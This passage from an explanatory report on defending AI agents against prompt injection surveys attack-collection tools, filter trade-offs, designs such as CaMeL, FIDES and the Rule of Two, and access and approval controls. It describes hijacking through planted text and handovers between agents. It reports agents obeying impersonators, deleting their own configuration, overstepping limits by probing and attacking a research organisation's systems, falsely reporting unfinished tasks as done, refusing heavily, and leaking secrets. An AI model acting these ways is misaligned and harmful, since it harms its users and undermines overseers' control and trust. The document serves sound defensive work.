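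To check this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and condensed the descriptions into a "dictionary" of techniques. They then scored how well the dictionary explained attacks from another source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stayed flat or slowly fell even as it collected more attacks.

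With only 40 tasks, a gap of eight would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two copies were equally vulnerable. The researchers repeated the comparison with imitation training and with Llama-3.1-8B. In these three further comparisons, PISmith's collection did worse twice, by one and two tasks, and better once, by one task. The results are reasonable evidence that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

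The choice of training method made a bigger difference on Qwen3-4B. Imitation training on the same 7,132 PISmith attacks reduced the worst result from 47.5% to 12.5%. However, the model then completed 54% of tasks without attacks, compared with 61% after reinforcement learning and 62% before either type of training.

The researchers' remedy, PIPETTE, changes both the collection of attacks and the training. The attacking tool gets an extra reward of

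S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is how well the known techniques explain it. A reworded old trick has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra.

PIPETTE then trains the agent to check whether outside text is trying to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores individual tokens in the agent's reasoning and tool calls:

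log(P₁ / P₂)

A token's score is log(P₁/P₂), where P₁ is the probability the model gives the token when told to ignore the planted text, and P₂ is the probability when told to obey it. A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would score log 6, or about 1.8, and training would make it more likely. Scoring each token helps to show which step of a long task went wrong, whereas a single reward for the whole task does not.

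After this training, the five fixed attacks had an average success rate below 0.5% against Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Persistent attackers, tested on three models, still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks. On GPT-OSS-20B, the number of hijacked tasks fell from 37 to four. The share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B completed rose slightly, from 62% to 65%.

These are good results, though the persistent attackers used small models and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The results also don't prove that variety was responsible, because PIPETTE's collection was larger as well as more varied. It collected 8,299 attacks from Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools. But a buyer who hears that a vendor trained its agent on thousands of attacks should at least ask, as Zorz does, how many of them were really the same attack.

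### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose the engineering firm's input filter checks a million documents. Ten contain an attack, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Real attacks flagged: 10 at most

Even if the filter caught every attack, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. At 5,000 documents a day, a reviewer would have to check 50 false alarms daily and would see a real attack about once every three weeks, which would make it hard to keep reading carefully.

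The false-alarm rate can be much higher than 1%. In Jin and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard wrongly flagged 28% of harmless documents, which would mean 280,000 false alarms per million harmless documents.

Vendors can make a filter less sensitive, but then it misses more attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 with safeguards was slightly easier to attack in coding than Opus 4.7, and defended this as a better balance between robustness and false positives. Vendors can also respond less drastically to an alarm. When Anthropic's browser classifiers detect an attack, they adjust Claude's behaviour, so the user need not lose the whole document to a false alarm.

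Adding a second filter has a similar trade-off. If an input filter and an action filter each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if either filter can stop the agent, and each wrongly stops 1% of harmless tasks, together they will stop about 2%. The misses are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a careful attacker would look for something that gets past both filters.

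### Can anyone solve the problem?

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* mentions this alongside Anthropic's report of zero successful attacks. The two claims mostly don't conflict, because OpenAI was discussing whether prompt injection can ever be fully solved, while Anthropic was reporting a result for browser-based attacks.

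OpenAI's view is about whether protection can be guaranteed, as is David C's warning that there may never be an equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. Failed attacks can't refute OpenAI's view, however many there are, because an attack nobody has tried might still succeed. Gavish, writing for Google, takes much the same position, saying that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". All three companies sell agents, which gives OpenAI's and Google's admissions some weight.

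The later gains show that a vendor can make known kinds of attack rare, at least in a product it controls. Some of this progress comes from the models themselves. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.7% in the browser and from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, on what appear to be the same tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant than Opus 5, a slightly stronger claim than the one in the Opus 5.5 system card.

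Safeguards have improved too. In a 2025 browser test, Anthropic found that the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with its original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Anthropic still described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem".

Successful attacks on browser agents may be getting rare enough to tolerate for some uses, as banks tolerate card fraud, but the evidence is nowhere near sufficient for an organisation to stop worrying about what its agent reads. Attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never worked in Anthropic's previous browser test, but testers then found attacks that worked nearly a third of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that adaptive attackers have repeatedly defeated defences that looked strong on fixed tests, and Anthropic cites it as a reason to distrust such tests.

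A much better test of the zero result would be a prize contest in which skilled people attack the finished product with its safeguards on. Anthropic ran a one-week contest of this kind for Opus 4.8, but with the added safeguards off. It was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published the result.

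## Can a system be designed so that a deceived agent does little harm?

Training and filters make planted text less likely to deceive a model. Designers can also assume that some of it will succeed, and build the software around the model so that a deceived agent can do little damage. This assumption is reasonable because adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them (summarised in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*).

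Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to meet this standard. Their designs therefore restrict what the agent can do, in exchange for protection that doesn't require the model to recognise an attack.

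### Six ways to limit an agent

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
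| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that sets out every step, including calls to other models | Change the content that the program handles |
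| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, if it is in the retrieved material |

Context minimisation is mainly a defence against direct injection. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, the software then deletes the request, and the model answers using only the query's results.

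An agent with a narrow job can be protected without losing much usefulness. A customer service chatbot may need only a few actions, such as giving a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings, so an action selector would suit it well. The engineering firm's assistant does too many jobs for that, but it could use map-reduce for some of them. To collect the month's invoices for the accountants, for example, it could have a separate model read each file and return only a yes or no on whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file wrongly included, but they could achieve the same result by sending an actual invoice.

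### Planning before reading

Under plan-then-execute, the assistant would settle on three steps for the project manager's delivery confirmation before it opened a single email:

1. Search the manager's mailbox for the promised delivery date.
2. Look up the client's address in the customer database.
3. Email the date to that address.

If an agent plans its steps in advance, a stranger's message may turn up in its search but can't add a step that forwards a contract. The message can still affect the content of a planned step, so a client might receive the wrong date. This probably explains why planning in advance did so little against the data attacks in Choi and colleagues' tests. An attack that misleads an agent about who wrote something often needs no extra step.

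The design also fails when the right steps depend on what the agent reads. For example, nobody can plan how to "deal with the requests in this morning's email" without opening the email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks data-dependent and classifies the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks were data-dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

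### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed the dual LLM design in 2023. It gives tools to a planning model that never reads outside text, and leaves that text to a reading model that has no tools. At the engineering firm, the planning model would call the reading model to find the delivery date in the emails, and ordinary software would store the answer under a name such as DATE. The planning model would then write an instruction to email DATE to the client. The software would fill in the value when it sent the email, so the planning model would never see it. This solves much of the confused deputy problem, because the model that holds the manager's authority doesn't read the stranger's words.

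*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) develops this into a complete system called CaMeL. The planning model writes a short Python program. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call. Willison, who had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years, thought the paper did make progress.

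*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the limits of this guarantee. Untrusted text can't add a new branch to the program, but it can influence which existing branch runs. If the program is written to alert the manager when a delivery is late, a false email can trigger the alert. The email can't redirect the alert to someone else unless the recipient's address also comes from untrusted text, and the policy is needed for that case.

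Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on five models, testing each on 949 combinations of task and attack. They used a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent passes work to specialised agents. They gave each agent its own CaMeL protection but set no security policies.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
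| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The benchmark's attacks are now too weak to show much benefit from CaMeL on the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe without CaMeL, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. The case for using CaMeL on such models therefore depends on its guarantee, which also covers untried attacks.

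The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks that several agents share, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was smaller for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points, which suggests that better models can more easily write a program without seeing the data. The planning model still has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, and the researchers had to add this information to both benchmarks. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to create CaMeL, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

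### When one protected agent instructs another

About nine attacks still succeeded in those tests, and all of them exploited the handover between agents. Suppose the engineering firm has one agent that reads email, another that makes payments, and a coordinator that directs both. The coordinator's planning model never receives the email agent's findings. But if the coordinator's program includes them in a request to the payments agent, that agent treats the whole request, including any text written by a stranger, as instructions from its user. This can happen even though all three agents follow their own rules.

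This is a basic flaw in protecting agents one at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, it can arise in any hierarchy of two or more agents that has a source of untrusted text. To prevent it, they split each request into an instruction that the next planning model reads and a set of values that it can use but not see. The interpreter refuses to send an instruction that depends on any tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, and the completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

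An organisation that buys agents from different suppliers would find this hard to copy, because all the agents would have to use the same two-part format.

### How labels decide what an agent may do

Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that would break a rule about those labels. CaMeL's interpreter does this for the values in its programs. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES around the same idea.

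Each piece of data has a trust label and a list of people who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces, the result inherits the lowest trust and the highest secrecy among them. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. Only people who may read every input may read the result:

readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2)

At the engineering firm, the project manager might ask the assistant to summarise a client's situation from the customer record and an email that arrived from outside:

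| Item | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer record | Trusted | Project manager, sales team |
| Outside email | Untrusted | Project manager, the email's sender |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Project manager |

The assistant may show the summary to the manager, who is allowed to read both sources. It cannot send the summary to an outside address, because that would break both basic policies that Costa and colleagues describe. One policy allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. The other allows information to go only to people on its list of readers. Software checks both policies before the tool runs, so it would block the message even if the model believed the email that deceived it.

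The same rule prevents accidental leaks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Only Alex is allowed to read a reply based on both emails, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

However, labels applied this simply would also block the delivery confirmation. Once the assistant had read a stranger's email in its search results, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, including sending the client a date.

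FIDES deals with this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, much as the dual LLM design does, but only when reading it would make the model's context less trusted or more secret. A more detailed policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. The confirmation would go to the address in the customer database, even if the stranger's email gave a different one, but the date in the confirmation could still be wrong.

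The planning model sometimes needs information from the hidden text to choose its next step. FIDES lets it query the reading model, with the answer restricted to a set of options. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among four carries at most two. That is too little to contain a new instruction, but an attacker can still use the answer to mislead the planning model. For example, if the question is whether an email contains a meeting request, an attacker can get a yes by including one.

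### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, comparing it with an ordinary agent and a stricter one that hid all untrusted text and had no reading model. The completion rates below are simple averages over the benchmark's four settings, and the attack counts leave out cases the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Successful attacks, without → with policy checks | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with policy checks |
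|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 → 0 | 84.3% → 41.9% |
| Hides all untrusted text | 0 → 0 | 46.5% → 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 → 0 | 60.6% → 50.0% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even on the ordinary agent. The advantage of FIDES is that it completed more of the tasks with the checks on, by about 8 percentage points. The difference grew to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

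Replacing an unprotected agent with FIDES would still have cut an organisation's task completion rate from 84% to 50%. The paper's introduction says that hiding text reduces the completion rate by only 6.3%, but in the GPT-4o results, hiding alone reduces it by 23.7 points. The smaller figure may come from the tests with o1.

A secure agent should refuse some of the lost tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. If a stranger could have written the file, the policy correctly blocks the payment. Other failures were ordinary mistakes, such as mixing up the names of hidden values, and should become rarer as models improve.

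The zero in the attack column depends on good labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test whether the policies work, but companies don't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### Agents that work through a screen

Agents that operate a computer through its screen normally look at the screen before every step, but CaMeL doesn't let its planning model do this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) instead has the planning model write one long program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a notice about cookies. A second model looks at the screen and reports which case applies. The programs made 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five in AgentDojo.

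According to the paper, the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the isolation, and a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt the figure was 28%, which is the better guide to everyday use because somebody in a real office would have to work out which of the five attempts was right, and the failed ones might already have changed some files.

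Foerster and colleagues also tried a version based on FIDES, which consults the planning model again at every step. It completed 33% of 60 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 42% for the CaMeL version. Compared with an unprotected agent, the FIDES version used roughly 30 times as many tokens and the CaMeL version about twice as many.

Both versions prevent planted text from adding steps, but an attacker can still try to get the agent to take the wrong branch of the program. In one test, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice sent the agent to another website, because the program already included a step for dismissing such notices. Neither comparing the screen with the page's underlying code nor asking a second model for its opinion was a reliable check, and making the second check stricter caused more false alarms.

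Policies are much harder to write for agents that work by clicking on a screen. A rule can specify who may receive an email, but a click at a certain point on the screen might open a menu or delete a folder. If the engineering firm has a choice, it would do better to connect its assistant directly to the customer database than to have it click through the database's web pages.

### From research to products

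Microsoft has started to build FIDES into its products, though only as an experimental feature so far. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced the feature in May for Agent Framework, a developer toolkit. The developer labels each data source and specifies what each tool will accept.

In Microsoft's example, an attack fails even though it completely deceives the agent, which sorts bug reports for a software project. An outsider's report tricks the agent into opening a file of passwords and trying to post the contents as a public comment. The system lets the agent open the file but then treats everything the agent does as private, so it blocks the comment and asks a person to decide.

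GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and the software that connects agents to projects on GitHub have similar experimental support, though it doesn't yet cover all the assistant's tools. Neither of Microsoft's two articles reports how often the checks interrupt ordinary work, which a company would need to know before turning them on for everyone. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to the shell through which agents run commands, and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies it to leaks of private information.

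Microsoft acknowledges weaknesses in the Agent Framework version. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the system treats its output as trusted and public, which silently removes the protection. Treating unlabelled output as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept that. One untrusted item in the context also makes the rest of the run untrusted, unless the developer removes the item or has the system hide it. An assistant that opened a stranger's email early in a session could need approval for everything it did afterwards in that session.

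### A simpler rule

Organisations that can't label their data may want something easier to apply. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (for example, alter a record) or communicate externally.

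An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions, or the organisation needs another reliable way to check them.

The engineering firm's assistant has all three, so the firm would have to restrict one of them:

| Restriction | What the assistant could do | What the firm would lose |
|---|---|---|
| No untrustworthy input | Read email only from trusted senders | Help with enquiries from new clients |
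| No sensitive access | Work without client records or mailboxes | Most of the reason for having the assistant |
| No unsupervised outside actions | Write to trusted recipients, and draft other emails for approval | Some of the time the assistant saves |

The third option looks best for this firm. An agent can also change its configuration during a session, provided it can't change back. For example, it might research a supplier on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal files.

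The rule builds on Willison's test for data theft. The first two conditions are the same, but Willison's third condition covers only sending data out, and the rule adds changing state. Willison welcomed the addition because an agent that deletes records after a prompt injection does serious harm without stealing anything.

Willison soon objected, however, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as "safe", although an agent with both can do damage even without access to private data. One of the rule's creators replied that the rule's second property covers access to any system that matters, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without that access can change things only in places like a sealed test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram, and the same creator described the rule as a minimum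 standard.

The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. Under Meta's definition, an agent that reads public comments and updates the firm's public website has sensitive access, because false safety information on the site could hurt someone. A developer might reasonably think the agent has no such access, since everything on the site is public.

Many useful assistants need all three properties, and for them the Rule of Two amounts to requiring human approval. Meta accepts that some jobs, such as background processes, fit the rule badly. Labels are more flexible because they follow the data. Under the Rule of Two, the firm's assistant needs supervision whenever it could read a stranger's email, while a labelling system intervenes only after the assistant has read one.

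### False answers, policies and missing labels

None of these designs can ensure that an answer is true. Costa and colleagues point out that when an assistant is asked to summarise emails, one of them could tell the model reading them to produce an empty summary. The system would then send the empty summary to the right person without breaking the policy. Meta also says that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response. Labels could still help if the assistant displayed them, for instance by showing an engineer that a load limit came from a page that suppliers can edit.

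Labels can also miss indirect leaks. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier only if a confidential budget exceeds a certain amount. Even if the email doesn't mention the budget, its arrival reveals something about it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES deliberately ignores these leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them would mean banning nearly every outside action once the agent had read anything secret. Ignoring them seems a sensible compromise for most companies.

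Someone also has to write the policies. To add a set of tools to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, a developer must describe the format of each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from the tool's input to its output, and write or choose a policy for the tool. Microsoft suggests inferring safe settings from a tool's declared properties, such as that it only reads data. This would save a lot of work, but some attackers supply the tools themselves and could declare false properties.

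The hardest problem for a shared knowledge system is probably deciding which text to label as trusted. GitHub's software labels everything from a private project as trusted and everything from a public one as untrusted. This rule is easy to automate, but it ignores who wrote the text. If a malicious employee or someone with a stolen account writes to a private project, the software labels that text as trusted.

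An organisation's older data is harder to label. At the engineering firm, some fields in the customer database came from a public web form, staff have pasted passages from clients' emails into the wiki, and some of the assistant's saved summaries no longer record their sources. FIDES can label each field or document separately and record everyone who might have written to it, but only if the firm still has that information.

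The firm could trust only content whose author it can verify. That would be the safe choice, but most of the wiki would be untrusted, and the assistant could hardly send an email or update a record without asking someone first.

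## How much access and authority should an agent have?

Information-flow control and the Rule of Two limit what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text. An organisation also has to decide which files the agent may open, whose account it uses and which actions need a person's approval. These choices matter even if nobody attacks the agent, because agents also leak and damage data during ordinary work.

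### Harm without an attacker

In a test published in November 2026, the data security company Cyberhaven told agents to write and publish a report on a product's performance over six months. The agents could read internal documents, including confidential board papers and customer data. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026) reports that the models were DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1, and that the prompts explicitly required confidentiality.

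Three of the five models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. These three leaked in 57 of 60 runs (95%), and in 16 of those they made whole confidential files public. The other two models leaked in 30 of 40 runs (75%).

Cyberhaven sells software that protects company data, though it left its own product for agents out of the test. Human reviewers confirmed a leak in all 29 of the runs they checked, so the leaks seem real. But the test covered only one simulated company and one task, which ended in publication and so gave the agent an unusually good chance to leak something. The engineering firm should expect fewer leaks from an assistant that only answers colleagues than from one that writes its public newsletter.

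Singapore's and South Korea's AI safety institutes tested agents on a wider range of work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new staff, handling refunds and booking flights. Each institute built its own test system and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to everyone who had attended, including two people from another company. The meeting notes mentioned that the agent's employer might sue that company.

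Across both institutes' results, the agents met every requirement for correctness and safety in about 27% of runs, and mishandled data in some way in about 42%. Agents that completed a task correctly did not always do so safely. In the Singapore institute's runs of a customer service task, two of the models met every correctness requirement, but none of their runs was fully safe.

The exact rates depend a good deal on the test system. On the Singapore institute's six tasks, one model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs on Singapore's test system and 35% on South Korea's.

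An agent can also avoid leaks by doing less. UKP Lab, a German research group, scores agents on whether they share what a task requires and withhold the rest. GPT-5.4 leaked relatively little, mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was both capable and careful. Another study, described in LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026), found privacy violations in up to 51% of cases, with more violations among agents that completed more tasks. In one example, an agent negotiating a software renewal told the vendor its own side's tactics. Opus 4.7's result suggests that developers can overcome the tendency of more capable agents to leak more.

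Similar incidents have happened outside tests. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and exposed billing records. *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (The Hacker News, 2026) credits the company Glow with the discovery and says the leaks occurred during AI-assisted code reviews.

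*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine review, so it read all the variables set on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and it exposed passwords for working systems and access tokens for personnel data. Part of the evidence is the assistant's admission, which is much weaker evidence than a log. The article's tags also name a product from the security company NordLayer, so the story may have come from a vendor.

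Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products too, and its count doesn't measure how often agents cause damage. Still, accidents are much better documented than thefts through planted text, partly because no attacker is trying to hide an accident such as a screenshot posted on a public website.

### Agents that take orders from the wrong people

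An agent with a mailbox or a chat account receives messages from many people, only some of whom have the right to give it instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email, chat, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

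The agents obeyed most requests from people other than their owners, unless a request looked openly harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

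Another researcher changed their display name to match an owner's. In the channel where the agent had already been talking to this person, it checked the account number behind the name and refused. In a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the impostor administrative access.

These are case studies, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The researchers also gave the agents far more freedom than a sensible company would, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions. In several other cases the agents resisted. But the impersonation worked because the agent had to infer from a conversation who was in charge. Software can instead check an account number every time, in every channel, without relying on the model.

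### Old permission mistakes become easy to find

Suppose somebody at the engineering firm saved a salary spreadsheet in 2019 in a folder that all 200 employees could open. For years this did no harm, because nobody knew it was there. Reading 10,000 files at one minute each would take a person about four working weeks. An assistant can search them in seconds, and an employee using it doesn't need to know the file's name or the right search terms.

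Microsoft's rule that Copilot retrieves only what the user may already open does not protect a spreadsheet that every employee may open. The permission was always wrong, but before the firm introduced the assistant, it was unknowingly relying on the spreadsheet being hard to find.

*Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2026) shows how an attacker can use an agent to search an organisation's files. Barradell-Johns leads a team at Pen Test Partners that organisations hire to attack them, and says the team regularly finds passwords and private keys in SharePoint files that ordinary users can open. SharePoint sites in organisations with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence get an agent by default, sometimes without the organisation noticing. In one assessment, SharePoint blocked a tester with view-only rights from opening a file of passwords, but the agent printed the file's contents.

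When the agent read files for the tester, the tester also did not appear in SharePoint's ordinary lists of who had opened them. Microsoft offers administrators separate tools that record who used an agent and which files it read, but according to Barradell-Johns, even mature organisations rarely monitor anything about these agents except their cost.

The remedy is mostly established security practice. The firm should remove secrets from shared files, correct the permissions on whatever has to stay, and require approval for new agents, ideally before switching the assistant on. Its security team could use the same search to find exposed files first.

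### Limits on access

The usual starting point is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs. This limits the damage an attack or a mistake can do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies give examples of excessive access, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also warn against checking permissions only when the agent starts up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

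A broad permission, such as the ability to run commands, can let an agent get around the limits of its narrower permissions. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own an agent asked it to delete an email. The agent had no tool for deleting email, but it could run commands, so it wiped its whole email setup after the researcher agreed. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the original email was still on the provider's server. Someone who checked only the agent's email tools would have concluded that it couldn't delete anything.

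Read-only access is a good default because it protects records from damage and can be widened later, though it does not prevent leaks. Cyberhaven's agents needed to read company documents to write their report, but they did not need permission to publish everything they could read. The firm should therefore grant read and publish permissions separately.

Giving each agent a separate identity lets the firm tell an employee's actions from an agent's and shut off one agent without locking anyone else out. The joint guidance from the six agencies recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not on it. But an identity does not by itself limit what the agent can reach. A sensible arrangement would let the assistant open only what both it and the person asking are allowed to open. The assistant could then never open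 the salary records, even for the managing director, unless the firm had cleared it to do so.

Agents prove their identity with keys or tokens, which other people can steal. The joint guidance warns about keys that never change or that several agents share. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that such secrets leak easily. When a developer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to stop asking about a command, the program saves the command in a file, including any password it contains. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public projects. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) says some were in stored transcripts of conversations with agents.

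Short-lived credentials limit the harm from a leak, because a credential that expires after an hour is useless to somebody who finds it the next day. They do not protect against somebody who deceives the agent while its credential is still valid.

Limits on outgoing connections restrict which outside systems an agent can send data to or harm. 商傳媒 describes a stress test by the start-up Trajectory Labs in which an agent running on Gemini 4 Argon was looking for the answer to a mathematical problem that didn't exist. It sent more than 36,000 requests to the systems of the research organisation Epoch AI in three hours, tried SQL injection, probed for administrators' credentials and posed as an employee. That is more than three requests a second, too many for a person to check as they happen. A list of permitted addresses that didn't include Epoch AI's would have blocked the first request.

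Such a list works less well when people publish through a site that the agent needs. The 13,000 screenshots went to GitHub, which most software teams could not block. A company in that position has to control both which sites the agent can reach and which projects and accounts it can post to.

### How much protection does approval give?

Requiring a person to approve serious actions can work as a safeguard only if the request reaches that person, describes the action accurately and gets proper attention.

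In Cyberhaven's test, agents often didn't ask the user for permission before publishing. The simulated user told any agent that did ask to use its own judgement. In 69 of the 87 leaks, the agent had not mentioned the relevant material to the user, so even a perfectly careful user could have prevented at most 18. In 54 of the leaks, the agent published before the user had replied at all. The software should stop the agent from publishing anything until somebody has answered.

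An approval request can also hide details that the approver needs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of a button labelled "Update customer record" that makes a direct change to a live database. When several agents share a task, one button may approve steps by all of them, and no screen shows the whole sequence. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues deceived asked for approval, but their explanations repeated the agents' mistake. The approval screen should therefore show the recipient, content and attachments taken from the pending action, not from the agent's summary of it.

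People who see dozens of harmless requests from an agent each day may start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Nguyen and colleagues describe this risk and point out that an attacker could hide a dangerous request among routine ones, but they don't measure how often it happens. Good figures on how often people approve requests without checking are hard to find, which is a serious gap because many safeguards depend on approval.

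The engineering firm could collect its own data on how often people approve requests they should refuse. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. The firm could similarly insert occasional harmless test requests, such as one to email a drawing to the wrong client, and count how many its staff approve. If they approved 20 out of 50, the firm would know that requiring approval stops only about 60% of such mistakes.

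Fewer approval requests would probably help more than reminders to be careful. The firm could let the assistant search and draft freely, and require approval only for actions that send something outside the firm or cannot be undone. If nobody answers a request in time, the software should treat it as refused. Nguyen and colleagues warn that some systems treat it as approved, which would let an attacker get a request through by submitting it on a Friday evening.

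The joint guidance suggests requiring several agents to agree on moderate-risk actions, and a person to agree as well on high-risk ones. Agreement between agents could catch random errors, but it protects less well against planted text, because agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

### Logs, stopping and undoing

An organisation needs logs to tell what happened and what to repair, although logs don't prevent anything. They have to come from the software around the agent, because an agent's own reports can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state showed it hadn't.

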